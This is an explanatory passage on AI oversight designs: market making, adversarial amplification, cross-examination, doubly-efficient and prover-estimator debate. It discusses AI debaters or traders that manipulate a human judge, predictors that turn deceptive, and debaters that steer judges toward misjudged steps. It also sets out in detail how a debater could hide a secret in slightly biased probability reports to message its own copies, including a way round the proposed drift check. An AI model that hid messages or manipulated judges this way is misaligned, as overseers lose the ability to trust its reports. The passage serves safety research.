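*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) assigns the two jobs to separate models. A predictor estimates what a person will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. A trader then writes an argument meant to move the person's belief as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor makes a new estimate, and the two repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

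The names come from prediction markets. Suppose a share that pays one dollar if a statement is true costs *p* dollars, and a share that pays one dollar if it is false costs 1 − *p*. Someone who can change the probability of the statement to *q* can expect a profit, for each dollar spent, of

- (*q* − *p*)/*p* from buying "true" shares, if *q* is above *p*;
- (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*) from buying "false" shares, if *q* is below *p*.

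At a price of 40 cents, a trader who raises the probability to 60% makes an expected profit of 50%, and one who lowers it to 20% makes 33%. If the price stays at 40 cents, traders presumably can't change the probability much. In Hubinger's design, the trader changes a person's belief by making arguments, so a stable estimate should show what the person would believe after hearing every argument that could sway them. Debate covers only the best arguments for two positions.

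Market making needs one of amplification's limits, which is that the trader must optimize only the reward for its current step. Otherwise, it could release information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes the listener's mind, and Christiano concluded that this problem made her proposal untenable.

Hubinger considers the trader's one-step limit an advantage over debate, where an agent has to plan for the verdict at the end. To make sure that a debater doesn't scheme across many debates, people would have to find out how far ahead it plans. For a trader, they would only have to check whether it plans more than one step ahead, which he thinks is considerably easier.

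But the design doesn't limit what the trader can write to the person, and training reinforces whatever moves the person's belief furthest. If some messages could turn the person against the project, the trader might find them. Hubinger concedes that false arguments may be more convincing than true ones. The predictor would then learn to report the person's false belief accurately. Hubinger hopes that cross-examining earlier versions of the trader would expose lies. This wouldn't stop the predictor from becoming deceptive, so he adds a separate penalty, based on the judgment of a person who inspects the predictor with the predictor's own help.

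A reader objected that market making can't handle questions as hard as debate can. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they have seen. If each argument can add only two numbers, adding 1,024 numbers takes about ten steps of debate but about a thousand arguments in market making. The person could shorten this by trusting the predictor's answers about smaller groups of numbers, as workers do in an amplification tree. But then two wrong answers could support each other, unless each answer relied only on simpler ones.

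Hubinger's three proposals include no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified form of market making using existing models without further training. One copy of a model gave a judgment and a probability, and another wrote an argument to change that probability. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or once the last three probabilities differed by at most 0.2.

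The tests covered 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, ethics and common sense. Compared with the model's first answer, accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. For GPT models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. Some of the improvement may have come simply from giving the model more time to reconsider.

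The experiment by Gho and colleagues had no human judge whose beliefs the trader could manipulate. They assumed that both copies took part in good faith, and they left deceptive traders for later work. The results therefore concern accuracy and don't test Hubinger's reasons for thinking market making might be safe.

### Producing answers or evaluating them

Ought had already caused a dispute when it changed its approach in a way that brought back a reward for convincing people. It had been studying how to split up the work of producing an answer, which a model could then learn to imitate. It switched to splitting up the work of evaluating an answer, which gives developers a score for reinforcement learning. In the prime count, a model might propose 171, and workers would check its counts for smaller ranges. Training would then reward the proposals the workers accepted.

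Wei Dai argued that training could exploit any flaw in such an evaluation, even if the model did not intend to. A model's thoughts about something unrelated might happen to trigger a flaw and earn a high score. Training would then reinforce that line of thought. An overseer looking for a plan to deceive people would find none, because the search for the flaw took place in the training process and not in the model's thinking.

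Hubinger answered that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer could inspect earlier versions to find where the problem began. If developers had saved 1,024 versions, the overseer could find the last good one in about ten inspections by repeatedly halving the range. The overseer wouldn't need to be certain about every model, since developers could retrain any it couldn't understand. Dai replied that training might use far more computation than the model does and eventually find every flaw, and that future training methods might not be gradual. Hubinger mostly agreed with Dai about the risk, and was more reluctant than Christiano to give up pure imitation.

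Christiano wanted to use reinforcement learning because he expected systems trained without it to fall behind. He also thought imitation would fail once the tree became too capable for the model to copy, since a poor copy of a good answer may be useless. Dai suggested that the tree could adjust to the model, as a teacher does to a child, by setting harder tasks and going back to easier ones when the model stopped learning. Saunders leaned toward imitation where possible, but thought some tasks might be much easier with rewards.

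Christiano's more important reply was that people have to learn to oversee a trained model's reasoning anyway, because even a model trained only to imitate might develop a harmful goal and hide it. To detect this, the overseer would need to know everything relevant that the model knows. An overseer with that knowledge could also refuse to reward answers that merely look good.

Imitation doesn't remove the need for oversight, but oversight is harder when training rewards persuasion. Suppose that one possible answer in a thousand is misleading, and that an overseer misses one misleading answer in a thousand. A single random answer then has a one in a million chance of being misleading and getting past the overseer. If training tries a million answers, the chance that at least one misleading answer gets past the overseer is about 63%, and training reinforces that answer if it scores well. With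 imitation, the overseer still has to catch accidental failures, but training doesn't search for failures the overseer misses.

### Whether the protections add up

Adversarial amplification comes closest to combining the protections of amplification and debate. The model still learns from people's answers, and the adversary isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. However, this method offers only part of what debate is meant to offer. The adversary can find an error that people would correct if they looked in the right place, but it can't suggest a question they failed to ask or explain why they are wrong.

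An opponent that does those things has to influence people's thinking. Once training rewards it for succeeding, developers can't rely on imitation to keep it harmless. In the synthesis, developers exchange one protection for the other by changing α. In market making, the predictor only makes predictions, but it predicts the opinion of someone the trader has been trying to sway.

Developers who add an opponent can still keep amplification's other limits. Market making limits reward to one step, and a trained Questioner can work with little time and input. These limits make long-term scheming harder, but a single short message can still mislead a person.

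## What happens when debate is built from small, isolated steps?

Breaking a debate into small, isolated steps can protect it by limiting what the judge has to evaluate. For this reason, Irving and colleagues argued for short statements in 2018, and Ought showed each judge only one step of an argument. Later designs ask the judge to check a single step out of thousands or millions. Some also briefly isolate the debaters by questioning copies of them that know less than they do.

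### Questioning a copy that knows less

Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. She supports her total with two claims, that there are five primes "between 1 and 11" and four "between 11 and 20". If Bob disputes the first claim, she lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If he disputes the second, she lists 11, 13, 17 and 19. Alice has counted 11 twice, but a judge who sees only the disputed claim has no reason to object to either list.

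Here Bob could simply complain about the word "between". In a long argument, he would have to notice every ambiguous word before Alice made use of it. Cross-examination lets him wait. He asks a copy of Alice, saved just after she made the two claims, whether the ranges include their end points. Whatever the copy answers, Bob has something to dispute:

| What the copy counts | Primes "between 1 and 11" | Primes "between 11 and 20" | What Bob disputes |
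|---|---|---|---|
| Both end points | 5 | 4 | The addition, because both ranges contain 11 |
| Only the upper end point | 5 | 3 | The second claim |
| Only the lower end point | 4 | 4 | The first claim |
| Neither end point | 4 | 3 | Either claim |

The copy, like an amplification worker, sees only limited input. It may be as clever as Alice, but it doesn't know which claim Bob will dispute, so it can't adjust its answer. Developers can create one by running the same model without the later messages. The protection disappears if Alice can leave the copy a hint, or if the copy can guess which claim Bob will dispute.

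Isolation also makes debate more powerful in theory. With unlimited computing power, debaters under cross-examination can settle every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for anyone to write down. Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about different parts of such a solution. If she is inventing the answers, the copies will eventually contradict each other.

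### Writing out every step and checking one

The 2018 theorem about debate assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the computation involves no randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed both assumptions. One of its examples is a long contract written by an AI, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions of dollars. Experts can't read every draft the AI writes during training, so the debate should need their opinion on only a few sentences. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does little work and that an honest debater doesn't need much more computation than solving the problem directly would take.

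If people always gave the same answer to the same question, simple rules would do. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. Alice can't hide an error that nobody can find, because Bob can go through the same steps himself. But people often disagree, and one person may answer differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each human judgment as a matter of chance, and have Alice report probabilities. At each step:

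1. Alice reports the probability that a person would say "yes", given the answers so far.
2. An isolated copy of Alice and an isolated copy of Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added, and only the part after the decimal point counts.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the answer at this step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's report.

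If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks people that one question many times. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to her report, and loses otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides the result.

The random numbers keep Alice from choosing convenient chance events, a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. Suppose her copy supplies 0.70 and Bob's supplies 0.55. They add up to 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25. This is below a reported probability of 30%, so the answer is "yes". As long as one of the two numbers is random and neither copy knows the other's number, Alice can't influence the result.

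Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rules with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear flaws. She leaves one out and reports a 75% probability that a person would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes this, raters need to look only at that study. Alice may also propose the plan for the review herself, but then she has to justify each part, and Bob can dispute those steps too.

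The debaters use their own predictions of what people would say, so during training only the judge's questions take up human time. Unlike the original form of debate, this one continues after training. Alice and Bob still go through the steps without people, and users trust Alice's answer only if Bob doesn't stop her.

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted machine can convince a much weaker checker of the answer to any PSPACE problem. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this result fails when the computation consults a black box, which the checker can question but not look inside. They use two competing debaters because human judgment is a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols with only one AI system for such computations. These protocols would not depend on a second agent's willingness to expose the first.

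### Why the judge's work depends on stability

The judge has to decide how close Alice's report must be to the true share of people who say "yes". The required accuracy depends on how much small errors affect the final answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number *K*. If the probability of "yes" changes by at most δ for every question put to people, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" changes by less than *K*δ.

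Suppose a procedure asks 1,000 questions and returns the answer to one of them, chosen at random. Raising the probability of "yes" on every question by one percentage point raises the probability of a final "yes" by one point, so *K* is about 1. Another procedure returns "yes" only if all 1,000 answers are "yes". If each answer is "yes" 99.9% of the time, the procedure returns "yes" 37% of the time, but if each is "yes" 99.8% of the time, it returns "yes" only 14% of the time. Lowering each probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the final probability by 23 points, so *K* is at least 230.

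The rules set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up. If every report is within 1/*d* of the truth, all the errors together change the probability of the final answer by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150, however many steps there are. The judge rejects a report that differs from the people's answers by 1/(4*d*) or more. Measuring this reliably takes 192*d*² ln 100 answers to the disputed question, which for a given *d* doesn't depend on the number of steps, *T*. Each debater has to simulate 192*d*² ln(100*T*) judgments at every step, so the debaters' work per step does grow with *T*.

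| | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 150 | 1,500 |
| Difference at which the judge rejects a report | 0.17 percentage points | 0.017 percentage points |
| Human judgments needed to settle one dispute | 19.9 million | 2 billion |
| Judgments each debater simulates per step, if *T* is 1,000 | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Judgments each debater simulates per step, if *T* is a million | 80 million | 8 billion |

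The number of judgments required grows with the square of the sensitivity, because halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples. In the worst case, *K* grows in proportion to *T*, and checking every step would be less work for the judge. The method saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

Even for *K* = 1, asking people the same question 19.9 million times is impractical. The formula gives an upper limit that is sufficient for the proof, and a sharper estimate of the sampling error reduces that number to about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, using somewhat different rules and constants. The result is best read as a claim about scaling, that a computation a thousand times as long needs no more human judgments if it is equally stable.

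The guarantee is also limited. Alice wins at least 60% of debates if she is right and plays honestly, and at most 40% if she is wrong and Bob plays honestly. To be right 99% of the time, developers would have to repeat each debate about 130 times and go with the majority result. For *K* = 1, the debaters also have to predict how likely people are to give a particular answer, to within about 0.08 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be too much to expect of AI systems, and they leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

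### Estimating where an error might be

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write down every step. For a large change to a computer program, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works before Bob said anything. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets her leave most of this out again, without letting her win by hiding an error that neither debater can find. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

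1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A program draws an answer at random according to Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. He may say how they are connected, for example that exactly one of them is false.
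4. The program draws a set of answers according to Bob's estimates and works out what they imply for the question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the lowest level, a person's judgment replaces the random draw.

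Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. Here, Alice has to say where Bob is wrong, whereas in older forms of debate Bob had to say where the error was.

In the false argument of 100 steps, one step is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob says the conclusion is false and exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one, so each is 99% likely to be true. Alice picks a step and says 99% is too low. In 99 debates out of 100 the step is true and she gains 0.01 points, and in the other it is false and she loses 0.99. On average she gains nothing, whereas under the older rules she would have won 99% of the time.

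But even if all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still claim that one is false without saying which. Alice can show only that he was wrong by 0.01 about the step she picks. The rules therefore need arguments to be stable, in a sense similar to *K*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. The value of ρ is 100 for the argument that needs all 100 steps, and about 4 for a claim that needs support from most of 99 papers and has it from 66.

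The rewards increase by a factor of ρ at each level, so that an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses once she catches Bob in an error. With ρ set to 4 and only one split, the first reward is worth up to 1/16 of a point, the next up to 1/4 and the last up to 1. In each case below, Alice says that the claim is true:

| Alice's claim | Bob's estimates | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True, supported by 66 of 99 papers | Honest | 0.06 |
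| True, supported by 66 of 99 papers | 17 of the 66 don't support it, but he doesn't say which | 0.26 |
| True, and depends on 100 true steps | One step is false, but he doesn't say which | 0.01 |
| False, with one hidden error in 100 steps | One step is false, but he doesn't say which | 0 |

Bob loses by lying about the 66 papers, because he has to be wrong by a quarter about each one to overturn the conclusion, but he gains by lying about the 100 true steps. An honest Alice with an unstable argument therefore loses reward she deserves. But Alice earns nothing for the false claim whether or not its argument is stable, and she would have earned 0.06 by admitting that it was false. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only for usefulness, not for safety. Without it, people may fail to get a true answer, but a well-trained Bob can still stop a false one from earning reward.

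Developers could also use Alice's average reward to tell when the method fails. If Bob plays nearly as well as possible, that average can't be much above the reward for an honest answer times the share of questions she answers correctly. In the example with one split, an average of 0.05 would mean that she is right at least about 80% of the time. A much lower average would be a sign that her answers are wrong or her arguments unstable.

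The difficulty is finding that Bob. The proof starts with a hypothetical Bob who knows nothing and corrects his estimates whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. After a limited number of corrections she no longer can, which shows that a good enough Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the right answers. Training would have to find him another way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice. The computation he needs also increases steeply with the number of subclaims per split. The formula for it contains a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to reach 100 steps through several smaller splits.

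Like the adversary in Hubinger's adversarial amplification, Bob makes estimates and no arguments. He gains nothing by persuading the judge. Isolation also matters, because at the lowest level the judge looks at evidence from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. However, Alice still chooses which subclaim reaches the judge, so she can steer toward questions that people get wrong. These guarantees, like those for doubly-efficient debate, are mathematical, and no experiment with trained models supports either design yet.

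### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge can settle a debate after reading 23 bits, even if the computation has a million gates. They also proved a lower limit, which shows that 23 is close to the minimum. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two places, depending on whether it is 0 or 1, so ten bits can lead to only about a thousand different places. If the right answer depends on every one of a million bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes about 20 readings. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most a few readings.

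The gap between 20 bits and 19.9 million human judgments comes from the two results' different assumptions. The first treats the judge as a fixed procedure that never errs and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The second allows for people who disagree and for honest debaters with limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both complications as open problems for their own result. They also leave open what happens if the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters don't know. Alice also has to write out the whole computation so that the judge can read so little.

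### Honest reports with a second aim

A judge who checks only one step can't see a pattern that extends over many steps. Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue examine this weakness in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. One of their examples is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and wins. She also wants the judge to believe that the owners neglected it, which nobody has asked about. Plenty of true evidence shows that the bridge is unsafe, so she picks the evidence that also points to neglect.

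The effect is measured under the rules of doubly-efficient debate. Alice has a secret that is either +1 or −1. At each step she works out an honest probability, then adds a small bias Δ if the secret is +1 or subtracts it if the secret is −1. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), Bob almost never has grounds to stop her and the verdict stays nearly the same. For *K* = 1, this allows a bias of just under 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. The judge rejects a report only when its error is about four times as large as that bias.

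One biased report reveals almost nothing. But the reports determine how often the answer at each step is "yes", and over many steps the difference adds up. Suppose that the true probability is 50% at every step, that someone reading the transcript knows this, and that Alice uses a bias of 1/2,400. The reader can guess her secret by checking whether more or less than half of the answers are "yes":

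| Steps in the debate | Chance that the reader guesses the secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1 million | 80% |
| 5.76 million | 98% |

Holland, Zhu and Xue prove that, in general, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until the reader knows most of what there is to know. Doubling the number of steps *T* doubles this lower bound, and doubling the bias Δ quadruples it. The proof requires steps whose outcomes are uncertain. Alice has no freedom in the prime count, because each number either is prime or isn't, but she has a great deal on questions that need human judgment.

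Stopping the debate can make matters worse, because the judge sees the exact number when Bob disputes a report. Alice's honest estimate is an average over a known number of samples, so it can take only certain values, such as 0.500 or 0.501. If adding the bias gives a value that subtracting it never could, a single report reveals the secret.

Alice might use such a channel to influence what people believe about other matters, or to leave messages for other copies of herself. Holland, Zhu and Xue doubt that rewarding her for accurate reports would prevent this, because she may care more about using the channel than about the reward. They propose letting Bob object to a drift as well as to a single report. When he objects to a drift, the judge asks people again about each of the last *W* steps, and Alice loses if her reports are, on average, too high or too low by at least 1/(4*d*√*W*). Averaging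 over many steps tends to cancel random errors but not a constant bias. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates, but an Alice whose reports have a constant bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins less than 1%.

This is stricter than the original limit of 1/(16*d*) only if *W* is greater than 256. With *K* = 1 and a window of 10,000 steps, the largest bias that might go undetected falls from 1/2,400 to 1/15,000. Alice would need about 39 times as many steps to reveal the same amount. But settling one objection would take about 600 billion human judgments instead of 19.9 million. The check also covers only a bias that keeps the same direction. Alice could reverse the bias at every other step so that the errors cancel in the average, and a reader who knew the pattern could still work out the secret. Holland, Zhu and Xue therefore claim only to limit the strategy they studied,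 not to keep transcripts free of hidden information.

### A small task for the judge, but not for the debaters

In amplification, limits on time, input and reward apply to every worker. In these debates, most of them apply only to the judge:

| Limit | Judge | Debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Settles one step or one small claim | May think for as long as their computing power allows |
| Input | Reads the disputed step and whatever it depends on | See the whole debate, except for the isolated copies |
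| Reward | Has no stake in who wins | Depends on the debate as a whole |

The small task protects the judge much as low-bandwidth oversight protects a worker. Alice can't wear down the judge over a long conversation if the judge reads only one step, and people are more likely to judge one step correctly than a whole argument.

Building debate from small, isolated steps does nothing to keep Alice from looking for a harmful result. Christiano wanted small steps to ensure that no harmful search begins. The proof for doubly-efficient debate instead allows a dishonest debater unlimited computing power and relies on an honest opponent to catch its false reports. Alice may still search for the one step that people misjudge, or plan a bias spread over a million steps. A copy of Alice that answers one question in isolation can't adapt its answer to the rest of the debate, but because it is the same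 model, it shares any harmful goal that training has given her.
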